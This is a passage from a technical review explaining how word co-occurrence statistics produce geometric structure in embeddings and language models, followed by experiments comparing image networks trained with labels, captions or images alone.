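| Man | 0.74 | −1.05 |
| Woman | −0.74 | −1.05 |
| Queen | −0.74 | 1.05 |

King minus man plus woman is (−0.74, 1.05), which is exactly the vector for queen. The four words form a parallelogram because changing gender moves a word by the same amount whether or not it is royal.

The logarithm is essential. If the embeddings approximate the raw ratio P_ij/(P_iP_j) instead, some eigenvectors encode products of attributes, and accuracy on analogies falls as the embedding gains enough dimensions to include those eigenvectors. Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference on Wikipedia with a standard benchmark of 19,544 analogies in 13 families. Embeddings built from the logarithm were more accurate than those built from the raw ratio, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimension.

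The model assumes that every combination of attributes has a word. This is false, but the model's account of analogies depends little on it. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise to the counts, and analogies still worked very well.

They also account for an earlier finding that analogies survive when researchers delete every sentence containing a pair such as "king" and "queen". The gender of "king" affects how often it appears near every other gendered word, so it can still be learned without "queen". In a vocabulary of n words, only about n entries of the matrix belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. Deleting them changes the matrix by an amount of order √n, whereas the eigenvalues for the attributes are of order n. When Korchinski and colleagues zeroed the matching entries in the Wikipedia matrix, accuracy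 barely fell.

The argument depends on the assumption of independence, which is only roughly true of real words. "Bank", for example, has several meanings, and each appears with different words.

Parallelograms can also arise in another way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) attributes additive analogies to *filler-role structure*, in which a representation is a sum of parts that each tie an item to a position. Representations trained on digit sequences should then satisfy ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩, and the closest match was correct in 99.2% of tests. This account and the co-occurrence account may well be compatible, since both build representations by adding independent parts. But positions, unlike co-occurrence counts, depend on order, so a parallelogram in a language model doesn't by itself show whether it came from filler-role structure or co-occurrence.

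### Why the months form a circle

Season, date and location vary continuously, so a short list of binary attributes describes them poorly. Researchers had already found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace both shapes to one regularity in text. Relative to how common each month is, two months appear together at a rate that depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March co-occur about as much as June and August.

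Number the months 1 to 12 and write C(m) for the entry of M* between months m apart, counting around the year, so that December is one month from January. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place. To find an eigenvector, multiply the matrix by a wave that goes through one cycle a year:

$$\sum_{m} C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi(i-m)}{12} = \cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}\sum_m C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12} + \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\sum_m C(m)\sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}$$

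The last sum is zero, because C is the same forwards and backwards while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a number, λ₁, so the wave is an eigenvector. A sine wave with the same period is another, with the same eigenvalue. Scaling both by the square root of λ₁ gives month i the coordinates

$$w_i = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\right)$$

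These twelve points lie on a circle in calendar order.

Waves with two or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors. Suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles a year are then 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. A constant eigenvector has a larger eigenvalue, but its entries are the same for all months, so centring the vectors removes it. The months therefore form a circle in the two most prominent directions, and the next directions add ripples. In three dimensions, the months trace a saddle shape like a Pringle.

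Karkada and colleagues checked this on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence of months did depend mainly on the interval between them, falling off roughly exponentially, and the word embeddings formed the predicted circle. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, also formed a circle when it was given the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by a month.

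The same reasoning applies to sequences that don't wrap around. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled curve, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so much about them. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance predicts that the main directions vary slowly across the map. Both word embeddings and Gemma roughly match this prediction. Slow variation also explains why a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from a few directions, because a weighted sum of slow waves approximates a straight line and each faster wave improves the approximation.

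### Deleting the months' direct co-occurrences

The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months appear together, so it does not depend on that information.

Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence matrix, not the text. For every pair of months, they set P_ij equal to P_iP_j, which makes the entry in M* zero, as if the two months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They kept all other entries for the 25,000-word vocabulary and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. This isolates the direct relations between months better than deleting sentences would, since deletion would also remove other words' co-occurrences. But it doesn't show what a model retrained on text without those sentences would learn.

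The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the deleted entries. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when choosing the directions to plot, because its use as a verb distorts its vector.

The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a time of year t_i when it is most common:

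$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)$$

The function g peaks at zero and falls off on either side. Averaging over the year makes the PMI of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their peaks. The matrix for the whole seasonal vocabulary then has the same wave-shaped eigenvectors as the one for the months, with eigenvalues that grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Zeroing the entries for pairs of months changes only 144 numbers, each at most 2 in size, so it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. With enough seasonal words, that shift is too small to change the leading eigenvectors much.

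The limited number of dimensions matters too, because a model with enough dimensions to fit every entry of the matrix would also fit the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, a model has to rely on patterns that many words share, and those patterns fill in what is missing.

Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation by rebuilding the embeddings from a tiny vocabulary. They recovered the order of the months using only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, with no direct information linking the months. They did not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen". The error fell as they added more words, and it fell faster with words from the 100 most seasonal than with words picked at random. They had chosen the seasonal words by their affinity to the months' embeddings, so their success is not very surprising. The failure of the number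 words is more informative, because it shows that not just any extra vocabulary is enough to recover the months' order.

This could make it hard to control a model's concepts by filtering its training data. Deleting the passages that directly connect a set of concepts may leave their relations almost unchanged, because thousands of other words carry the same information.

### Taxonomies split from coarse to fine

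Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same method to "is-a" relations. Their running example is a small hierarchy in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish".

They make two assumptions about words in such a tree:

- Apart from random fluctuations, which the theory ignores, the entry of M* for two words depends only on the number of steps between them in the tree.
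- This entry is positive and shrinks with every extra step.

On Wikipedia, the entries, averaged over many WordNet pairs, fell roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps). This formula gives 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", which are one step apart, 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower".

Swapping the two branches below any word leaves every distance in the tree unchanged. It follows that each eigenvector of M* can take one of two forms. Either it has the same value for all words at a given depth, or it contrasts the two branches below a single word and is zero everywhere else. With the fitted values, the leading eigenvectors of the seven-word tree are:

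| What the eigenvector separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| Flower from tree | 1.80 |
| Bird from fish | 1.80 |

The ordering theorem extends this pattern to any full binary tree that meets the two assumptions. The largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector with the same sign for every word, and the main split below a word high in the tree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main split below a word further down. In this example, a contrast between only the words "plant" and "animal" would score 1.80, the same as flower against tree. The full plant-animal split scores 2.71 because it also includes the words below those two, while flower against tree has no lower level to include.

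An embedding with few dimensions therefore keeps the broad categories and loses the fine ones. The four-item attribute example gave the same order, but it required someone to list each item's attributes, whereas this hierarchy comes from ordinary text.

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart needed real taxonomies with the right shape. They took 11,735 WordNet nouns, after filtering out ambiguous assignments of words to concepts, and searched for complete binary trees of 15 words. Only 21 starting words had any, and for each they sampled up to 5,000 trees. For every tree they compared the top k eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve, V_k, with the top k from the actual embeddings, U_k:

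$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2$$

This is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages k/15 for random directions. They compared whole sets because the theory gives some splits equal eigenvalues, and even slight noise can mix the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue.

Word2vec-style embeddings with 2,048 dimensions matched the predictions substantially better than embeddings with shuffled labels. They also did better than a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions. Seven-word trees are easier to find, and 144 starting words had them. Most of these also did better than the stricter control.

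The predictions also held for the *unembeddings* of Gemma 2B, an earlier model in the same family. These are the vectors the model compares with its final internal state to score each possible next word. The match was much weaker in activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. This is an important limitation because an unembedding is a fixed vector for each word, like a word2vec embedding, while the middle layers process the input text. The tests also provide little evidence about irregular taxonomies, and most taxonomies are irregular.

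In Nava and Wyart's results, vectors built from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone show roughly the same right angles that earlier work found in language models, where the direction for a concept such as "bird" is roughly the direction for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. The earlier work explained this arrangement by what it lets a model do, such as replace a bird with a fish without making it any less of an animal. The arrangement may still be useful to a model, but because co-occurrence alone can produce it, its presence is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchy.

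### How far pairwise statistics go in language models

Word2vec gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, whereas a language model's representation of a word changes with context. For example, when Gemma 2 2B is given only the month names, it places "May" off the circle of months at every layer. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", this distortion fades as the model processes the sentence.

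Next-word prediction also has a version of the co-occurrence matrix. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning everything that precedes the next word. They set an entry to 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and to 0 otherwise, then centre each column. They argue that training arranges words and contexts along the table's singular vectors, the counterpart of eigenvectors for a table that isn't symmetric, and learns the strongest first. In a toy dataset of sentences like "The organism that grows roots is tulip", the strongest direction separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

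This explains why a network learns more about how concepts relate from predicting words than from predicting labels. Several words can correctly complete "The organism that grows roots is", whereas a labelled photograph has one correct answer. Words that are correct in many of the same contexts end up with similar representations.

A context here is an ordered string, so "the dog chased the" and "the cat chased the" are different columns, and the theory accounts for word order, unlike M*. But it treats each context's representation as a free vector, as the proofs of neural collapse do, so it can't predict how a model handles a sentence the model has never seen. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 256,000.

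A more direct test of how much word order matters is to remove it from the training text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, on sentences with their words shuffled. After further training on normal sentences for particular tasks, the model still did well on many standard tests of language understanding. They concluded that such models succeed on these tests almost entirely by learning how often words occur together, including in groups of more than two.

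Abdou and colleagues (2022) qualified this result in *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, finding that the shuffled models had kept some information about the original order. This was partly because the words were shuffled before being split into smaller pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. They also identified tasks that do require word order, often so much that further training couldn't make up for its absence. The original result partly reflected the tests used, many of which a model can pass without knowing who did what to whom.

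In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) removed word order from the model's computation instead of its data. In a language model, components called *attention heads* move information between words. For each head, they measured the average attention from one word to another across a large body of text. They used these averages and the model's weights to predict how the average representation of each of the 1,000 most frequent words changes from layer to layer. They also tried two simpler rules. One divided attention according to how often words appear within five words of each other, and the other ignored all other words. The scores below are cosine similarities between predicted and actual representations, averaged over layers.

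| What sets the attention between words | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| Nothing (other words ignored) | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Adler and colleagues observe that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention. But the bottom row shows that most of the 0.834 comes from the model's trained weights, which are in every version. In GPT-2, using co-occurrence closes only about a third of the gap between ignoring other words and using the measured attention. In Gemma-2, it closes about a quarter. On Qwen-3-14B, the largest model they tried, the co-occurrence version was numerically unstable. All these figures concern a word's average representation, which leaves out whatever is specific to one sentence.

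The clearest evidence comes from Adler and colleagues' tests on 19 saved training stages of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. At each stage, they replaced the output of every attention head with an average that depends on which words are in the context but not on their order. They did this for the 1,000 most frequent words, which make up 65% of the text.

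For about the first 100 training steps, the replacement barely raised the models' loss, although the loss itself fell by more than three nats (the unit of −log p with natural logarithms) in that time. The difference began to grow around step 128, after some 270 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and was sharply larger by steps 1,000 to 2,000. During those steps, Pythia models develop *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The timing was the same in all three models, although the largest was 75 times the size of the smallest.

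By the end of training, the larger models had lower losses than the smaller ones, but with the order-free replacement their losses were all similar. The advantage of size therefore came from context-specific processing, which a model needs to tell "a dog chases a cat" from "a cat chases a dog".

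## Training experiments: the same images with labels, captions or no text

Since running text teaches a network how concepts are related, adding captions to photographs might change the concepts a network learns from them. Several research groups have tested this by training networks on the same photographs with different annotations or none. Most measured how well a linear probe could then sort new images into categories. A few also examined which images the networks represent as similar, where the differences are more interesting.

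### Words from captions against annotated labels

Sariyildiz, Perez and Larlus published one of these comparisons, *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* (2020), before CLIP existed. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 118,000 photographs from MS-COCO (COCO). Each photograph has five captions and labels for which of 80 kinds of object it contains. In one run the network predicted the object labels. In others it predicted tags, which the researchers made by taking the 5,000 most frequent words of certain kinds from the captions and discarding their order. They then fitted linear probes for three image collections.

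| What the network learned to predict | VOC | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 annotated object labels | 80.2 | 34.0 | 73.5 |
| Nouns from captions | 81.8 | 43.9 | 75.3 |
| Nouns and adjectives | 82.3 | 44.5 | 75.5 |
| Nouns, adjectives and verbs | 82.6 | 43.9 | 75.5 |

The ImageNet column gives accuracy, and the other two give mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above those without it. Tags from all three kinds of word beat the annotated labels by 2.4, 9.9 and 2.0 points.

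Nouns alone account for nearly all of this advantage. Adding verbs, the words most likely to name a scene relation, raised the score by 0.3 points on VOC, made no difference on COCO, and lowered the score by 0.6 on ImageNet. The tags probably helped because there were 5,000 of them, compared with COCO's 80 labels. A caption can mention a poodle, while COCO's list only has "dog". The advantage also depended on the network. With VGG-16, an older design, tags scored 79.4 on VOC and labels scored 79.9.

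Sariyildiz and colleagues also used whole sentences, hiding a word in a caption and training the image network to help predict it while a frozen language model read the rest. This raised the ResNet-50's score on VOC to over 87, and its ImageNet accuracy to between 48% and 52%, depending on how they combined image and text. That is a large gain over tags, but it doesn't show that the network learned relations. In one version, the sentence guided the network to the part of the picture that the missing word described, so the gain could come from learning where things are. The model could find something striped, but it couldn't match colours to shirts when a picture showed three shirts of different colours.

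### Robustness comes from the photographs

The original CLIP was unusually good at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture. When researchers collected a new set of test images in the same way as ImageNet's, most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP lost 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested one natural explanation, that language had given CLIP better concepts, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

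Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on unfamiliar images too, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Fang and colleagues used *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar images. The function β gives the acc₂ expected from an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same acc₁.

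Researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs with labels, and the same network with captions using CLIP's method. On most sets of unfamiliar images, both kinds of model showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the unfamiliar images. Neither came close to the original CLIP's effective robustness, which is accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. Starting caption training from the original CLIP's trained text encoder improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

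Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from a dataset that does make CLIP robust, 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs. They trained SimCLR on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on every caption, and was about as robust. The wider variety of photographs therefore explains most of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on photographs that nobody had labelled.

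To separate the effect of the loss from that of the annotation's content, one of their side experiments replaced each caption with the template "A photo of a" followed by the class label. CLIP training on these templates gave 50.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while ordinary classification gave 48.7%. Because the template and the label contain the same information, this small gap suggests that changing the loss made little difference. With the original Flickr text, accuracy was only 31.5%, although 94% of the texts contained the class name somewhere. Most of what people write under a photograph doesn't help to tell ImageNet's categories apart, and a test on those categories favours annotations that contain only the category name. These CLIP models also classify by matching an image to a class name, so a text encoder trained on too little text lowers the score as well.

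### Labels, images alone and captions on COCO

Santurkar and colleagues tested how well each kind of training prepares a network for categories it hasn't been trained on. They trained ResNet-50 encoders on about 120,000 COCO images, then fitted linear probes for 12 other tasks, such as identifying aircraft, bird species, car models, textures and scenes.

| Training on COCO | COCO's own categories | Mean of 12 new tasks |
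|---|---|---|
| Labels, as a classifier | 90.6 | 47.2 |
| Images alone (SimCLR) | 89.0 | 56.0 |
| One caption per image (CLIP) | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| Five captions per image, sampled in turn (CLIP) | 89.8 | 61.3 |

Networks trained with labels did best on the categories the labels name and worst on everything else. This fits the theory that training a classifier does little to preserve distinctions that none of its labels depend on.

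However, the 47.2 understates what labels contain, because the same labels gave higher means when Santurkar and colleagues used them in two other ways. In a variant of SimCLR, they matched each image with a different photograph that shared at least one object with it. This raised the mean to 58.7 without any text, slightly above CLIP with one caption. When they turned the labels into simple captions and trained CLIP on those, the mean reached 59.2. Changing how the labels were used in training therefore moved the mean by up to 12 points, more than twice the difference between images alone and five captions.

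This seems compatible with the near-tie that Fang and colleagues found between templates and classification, because they tested the categories that the labels named. On COCO's own categories, the simple captions and the classifier are also close, at 88.8 and 90.6. The choice of loss seems to matter mainly for distinctions that the labels don't name, so the classification loss probably explains some of the apparent weakness of labels.

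### Captions that only list objects

Those simple captions are the most useful part of the study for anyone interested in relations. Santurkar and colleagues generated them by listing the object labels in random order, so a photograph of a tennis player might be captioned "A photo of a person, a tennis racket, a sports ball, a car". The captions can include counts, as in "four bowls", but no verbs, colours or positions.

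They varied these lists in two ways. A complete list names every labelled object, while an incomplete one names a random subset. A consistent list always uses the same word for an object, while an inconsistent one switches between synonyms such as "car" and "motorcar" and varies the template. The scores are means over the 12 new tasks.

| Captions used to train CLIP | One per image | Five per image |
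|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 57.5 | 61.3 |
| Object lists, complete and consistent | 59.2 | not tested |
| Object lists, incomplete but consistent | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| Object lists, incomplete and inconsistent | 56.6 | 58.9 |

When each image had one caption, training on a complete list of objects worked better than training on a sentence written by a person. The sentence may describe who is doing what, but it usually leaves out some of the objects, and different annotators use different words for the same thing. Making the lists incomplete and inconsistent eliminated their advantage.

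Training with five human captions per image improved on images alone by 5.3 points, and training with the best five object lists improved on images alone by 3.3. The lists therefore gave about three-fifths of the benefit without stating any scene relations. Five people together mention most of what matters in a photograph, so the value of what they add beyond the object labels begins to show in the remaining 2.0 points.

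The other 2.0 points are a rough upper limit on what relations contributed, and their real share is probably smaller. One COCO photograph shows a rider on a horse clearing a fence. Its object labels would be "person" and "horse", whereas its captions mention a jockey, an equestrian competitor, hurdles and bushes, as well as the jump. The extra nouns could easily account for most of the gain, as they did for Sariyildiz and colleagues. Some of the benefit of having five captions also comes from varied wording. When GPT-J, a language model that never saw the pictures and so couldn't add new facts about them, wrote five paraphrases of one human caption, the mean rose from 57.5 to 58.9.

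The 12 tasks test whether a network can recognize the kind of thing, texture or place a picture shows. None of them tests relations, such as who is riding whom. A network could learn a great deal about relations from captions without improving its score, so these results show how much relations help with recognizing categories but very little about whether the network learned the relations. Testing that requires training on captions with shuffled or altered words and evaluating the network on the relations themselves.

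### When captions make things worse

COCO's captions are unusually good, because its annotators followed instructions. Santurkar and colleagues repeated the comparison on two collections from the web. Conceptual Captions uses the descriptions that websites attach to images, filtered for quality, with names replaced by general terms such as "pop artist". The other collection, YFCC, uses unfiltered titles from Flickr. The mean scores on the 12 tasks were:

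| Training images | Images alone (Conceptual Captions) | Conceptual Captions with text | Flickr with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 34.7 |
| 200,000 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 39.5 |
| 500,000 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| 2 million | 54.5 | 65.3 | 63.9 |

SimCLR stayed at around 55 on Flickr images too. Captions reduced accuracy on small datasets and began to raise it at about 50,000 images for COCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for Flickr. In a small, varied dataset, a word may appear too rarely for a model to learn what it refers to.

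Santurkar and colleagues estimated that one image with a descriptive COCO caption was as useful for training as two from Conceptual Captions or five from Flickr. To check that the photographs weren't responsible, they kept the same 100,000 Flickr images and replaced the titles with captions written by BLIP, an image-captioning model. The mean rose from 34.7 to 54.8, and to 58.8 with five BLIP captions per image. How much a network learns from the same photographs therefore depends on whether the text describes them. However, BLIP had learned from other captioned images, so its captions brought in knowledge from outside the dataset.

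Because SimCLR stopped improving while CLIP continued to improve, Santurkar and colleagues suggested that captions could help more than any number of extra images. They also pointed to image-only models that other researchers had trained on 100 million photographs, which did only slightly better on these tasks than CLIP trained on two million. The suggestion went too far, because it rested on the image-only methods and model sizes of the time, and later work with much larger models found no such limit.

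### Ten million images: the same accuracy, different neighbours

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same ten million web images. Both used the same type of image encoder and made 20 passes through the data. CLIP also received the captions. Linear probes gave these accuracies:

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
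| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |

Overall accuracy on ImageNet was nearly identical, but CLIP was 20.6 points better at telling car models apart. Two car models can have almost the same shape and colour, so a network that learns by matching crops of one photograph gains little from separating them. A web caption often gives the make and model, which fits the theory that captions preserve the factors they mention. The flower result is an exception, so captions evidently don't help with every fine distinction. Perhaps people selling cars online name the model more reliably than people photographing flowers name the species, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often either happens.

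They then searched the training images for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that only CLIP represented as similar tended to show the same type of object, or contain the same written text, in different visual styles. Pairs that only DINO represented as similar tended to share colours or style. DINO was also less affected by changes in orientation.

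A network can be accurate and still have quite different neighbours. Suppose two networks represent four cars by make and colour. On the make axis, Hondas are at −1 and Fords at +1. On the colour axis, red is at −1 and blue at +1. One network then stretches the make axis to three times its length, and the other stretches the colour axis instead. The distances from the red Honda become:

| Distance from the red Honda to | Make stretched | Colour stretched |
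|---|---|---|
| The blue Honda | 2 | 6 |
| The red Ford | 6 | 2 |

A linear probe separates Hondas from Fords perfectly in both networks, but the red Honda is closest to the other Honda in the first network and to the other red car in the second. The two networks would therefore give different results when used to search for similar pictures or to learn a new category from one example.

Real networks differ by more than stretching, as DINO's low score on car models shows. The evidence for the different sense of similarity is also weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Pairs selected for extreme disagreement don't show how often the models disagree, so Liu and colleagues ran two numerical checks. For pictures of different letters and digits, the mean cosine similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, which suggests that CLIP separates them better. For simple patterns such as grids and dots,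 it was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. This difference is very small, so it is weak evidence for the claim that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure. Raw cosines are also hard to compare across networks, because one network may give higher values to all pairs. A rank-based measure such as RSA would avoid this problem.

Finally, they attached each frozen encoder to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. On questions that require reading text in the picture, accuracy was 47.5% with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO. On the other groups of questions, the two were within half a percentage point. With a different language model, CLIP was also ahead on general questions, 57.9% to 54.0%, so the apparent value of captions depends partly on which language model uses the representations.

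Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's randomly initialized text encoder with a language model pretrained on large amounts of running text. Average accuracy on the questions fell slightly, from 41.4% to 40.5%. Any relations between words that the language model had learned from that text therefore didn't improve the image encoder on this test.

### Two billion images: image-only training catches up

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made a similar comparison with two billion web images and encoders of one to seven billion parameters. For the image-only side they used DINOv2, a successor to DINO. They attached each frozen encoder to the same language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures, in four groups. With encoders of two billion parameters, the scores were:

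| Training data | General | Knowledge | Vision-centred | Text and charts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images with captions (CLIP) | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| All images, no captions | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Only images containing text, no captions | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| Only charts, tables and documents, no captions | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 | 53.7 |

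CLIP's lead over image-only training on the full dataset came entirely from the text and chart group. Averaged over the other three groups, the two are within a tenth of a point of each other. Changing the selection of training images also closed that gap, as the bottom two rows show. Images containing text made up 50.3% of the collection, and charts, tables and documents only 1.3%. An image-only encoder trained on either subset matched or slightly beat CLIP, with images repeated so that each model still saw two billion examples. Language still influenced this training indirectly, because Fan and colleagues used a vision-language model to select the images.

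Larger image-only encoders caught up with CLIP without any filtering. CLIP stopped improving at about three billion parameters, while image-only encoders kept improving and had the higher average score from five billion parameters upwards. A seven-billion-parameter encoder that saw eight billion examples also closed the gap with CLIP on text and charts. The improvement with size depended on variety in the photographs. When Fan and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder only on ImageNet, larger versions were no better than smaller ones.

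People still shape image-only training through the data and the objective, as *Position* (2026) points out. Fan and colleagues, for example, used a collection that other researchers had curated for training CLIP. *Position* also describes DINO models getting worse as researchers added more generic images that weren't centred on one object, because two crops of a busy scene may show different things. Fan and colleagues found the opposite trend with larger models and a newer method, so adding variety doesn't always have the same effect.

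Fan and colleagues proposed that image-only encoders work so well with language models because the encoders' representations gradually become more like those of language models. They gave images from Wikipedia to the encoders and the matching captions to two versions of Llama 3.1, then measured how well the two sets of representations matched without any training to align them. Training the encoders on the web collection instead of DINOv2's original images improved the match. Increasing the encoder from one to seven billion parameters helped a little, and increasing training examples from two billion to eight billion helped most.

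This is evidence that images carry some of the same concept relations as text, and that a network extracts more of them with more training. The comparison included only image-only encoders, so it doesn't show that they match language models as well as CLIP does. It also doesn't show that the better match caused the better answers.

Good answers about written text don't imply that an encoder has learned what the words mean, either. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* reports a test in which the one-billion-parameter encoder trained by Fan and colleagues was given pictures of country names, and the researchers checked whether the capital was among the ten nearest words. It never was in 60 attempts, while a small CLIP model succeeded 55% of the time and the two largest DINOv3 models 60%. An encoder can preserve the shapes of letters well enough for a language model to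 read them without placing "germany" near "berlin". Fan and colleagues' larger encoders might do better.

### Birds and the parts a network relies on

Kibria and Lafond examined the internal representations of networks with almost the same accuracy in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026). They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and two copies of an image encoder already trained on ImageNet's labels. They trained one copy to name the species and the other to help a mostly frozen language model write captions. The captions describe features such as a red crown or a black beak, and mention neither the species nor the background. Both copies then received the same further training on species labels.

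The copy trained only on labels reached 85.7% accuracy, and the one that had also learned from captions reached 84.7%. Kibria and Lafond next computed *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each region of a picture contributes to the network's output, and compared them with annotations marking the bird and its parts. They used two methods for making the maps. In the one that takes account of the predicted species, the results were:

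| Measure | Labels only | Captions, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of saliency on the background | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Saliency near marked parts, relative to the rest of the bird | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Average confidence as the most salient regions are covered | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| Average confidence as the least salient regions are covered | 0.772 | 0.705 |

Training on captions moved some of the saliency from the background to the bird, and towards parts such as the beak and wing. Covering the most salient regions also reduced the caption-trained network's confidence more. The other method gave differences in the same directions, but the one for the marked parts was much smaller. However, the caption-trained network was less stable when the least salient regions were covered.

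Kibria and Lafond repeated the procedure on photographs of cats and dogs, with machine-written captions that described the surroundings as well as the animal. The share of saliency on the background still fell, from 0.528 to 0.479. The bird result may therefore not be fully explained by captions that describe bird parts and omit the background. Describing a scene may teach a network to separate the animal from its surroundings instead of ignoring the surroundings.

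The wider spread of the label-only network's saliency might also come from extra training on labels, since it had two rounds of training on species names and the other network had one. Each kind of network was trained only three times. The extremely small p-values come from comparing thousands of individual pictures, so they are little help in estimating how much the result would vary between new runs. Saliency maps are an imperfect guide to what a network uses, although covering parts of the picture provides a partial check.

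### Reconciling the comparisons

Much of the disagreement about whether captions help comes from differences in scale. With 100,000 images and poor captions, a network learns less than it would from images alone. With a few million images and a ResNet-50, captions clearly help. With billions of varied images and very large encoders, image-only training matches caption training's average score on questions about pictures. The image-only plateau that Santurkar and colleagues observed therefore came from their methods and datasets. Fan and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they trained their own models only on ImageNet. The two groups also used different tests, so captions might still help a very large network distinguish car models.

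The choice of test explains much of the remaining variation in results. CLIP and DINO had almost the same ImageNet accuracy after training on ten million images, and Kibria and Lafond found a difference of only one point between their bird classifiers. The networks differed more in how they handled car models and written text, which images they placed close together, and which parts of a picture they relied on. Captions therefore change which images a network treats as similar more than they change its overall accuracy, at least in matched comparisons at moderate scale. The claim about accuracy is well supported. The different experiments also agree about similarity, but their measurements of it are fewer and less rigorous.

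The number of label categories can also change which images a network treats as similar. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch on ImageNet photographs, with either the usual 1,000 categories or far fewer. Very coarse labels were enough to produce representations that agree with human ones, so finer labels don't necessarily produce more human-like concepts. In the main experiments, however, the coarse labels came from dividing up the representations of an already trained network, so they contained some information from that network about which images belong together.

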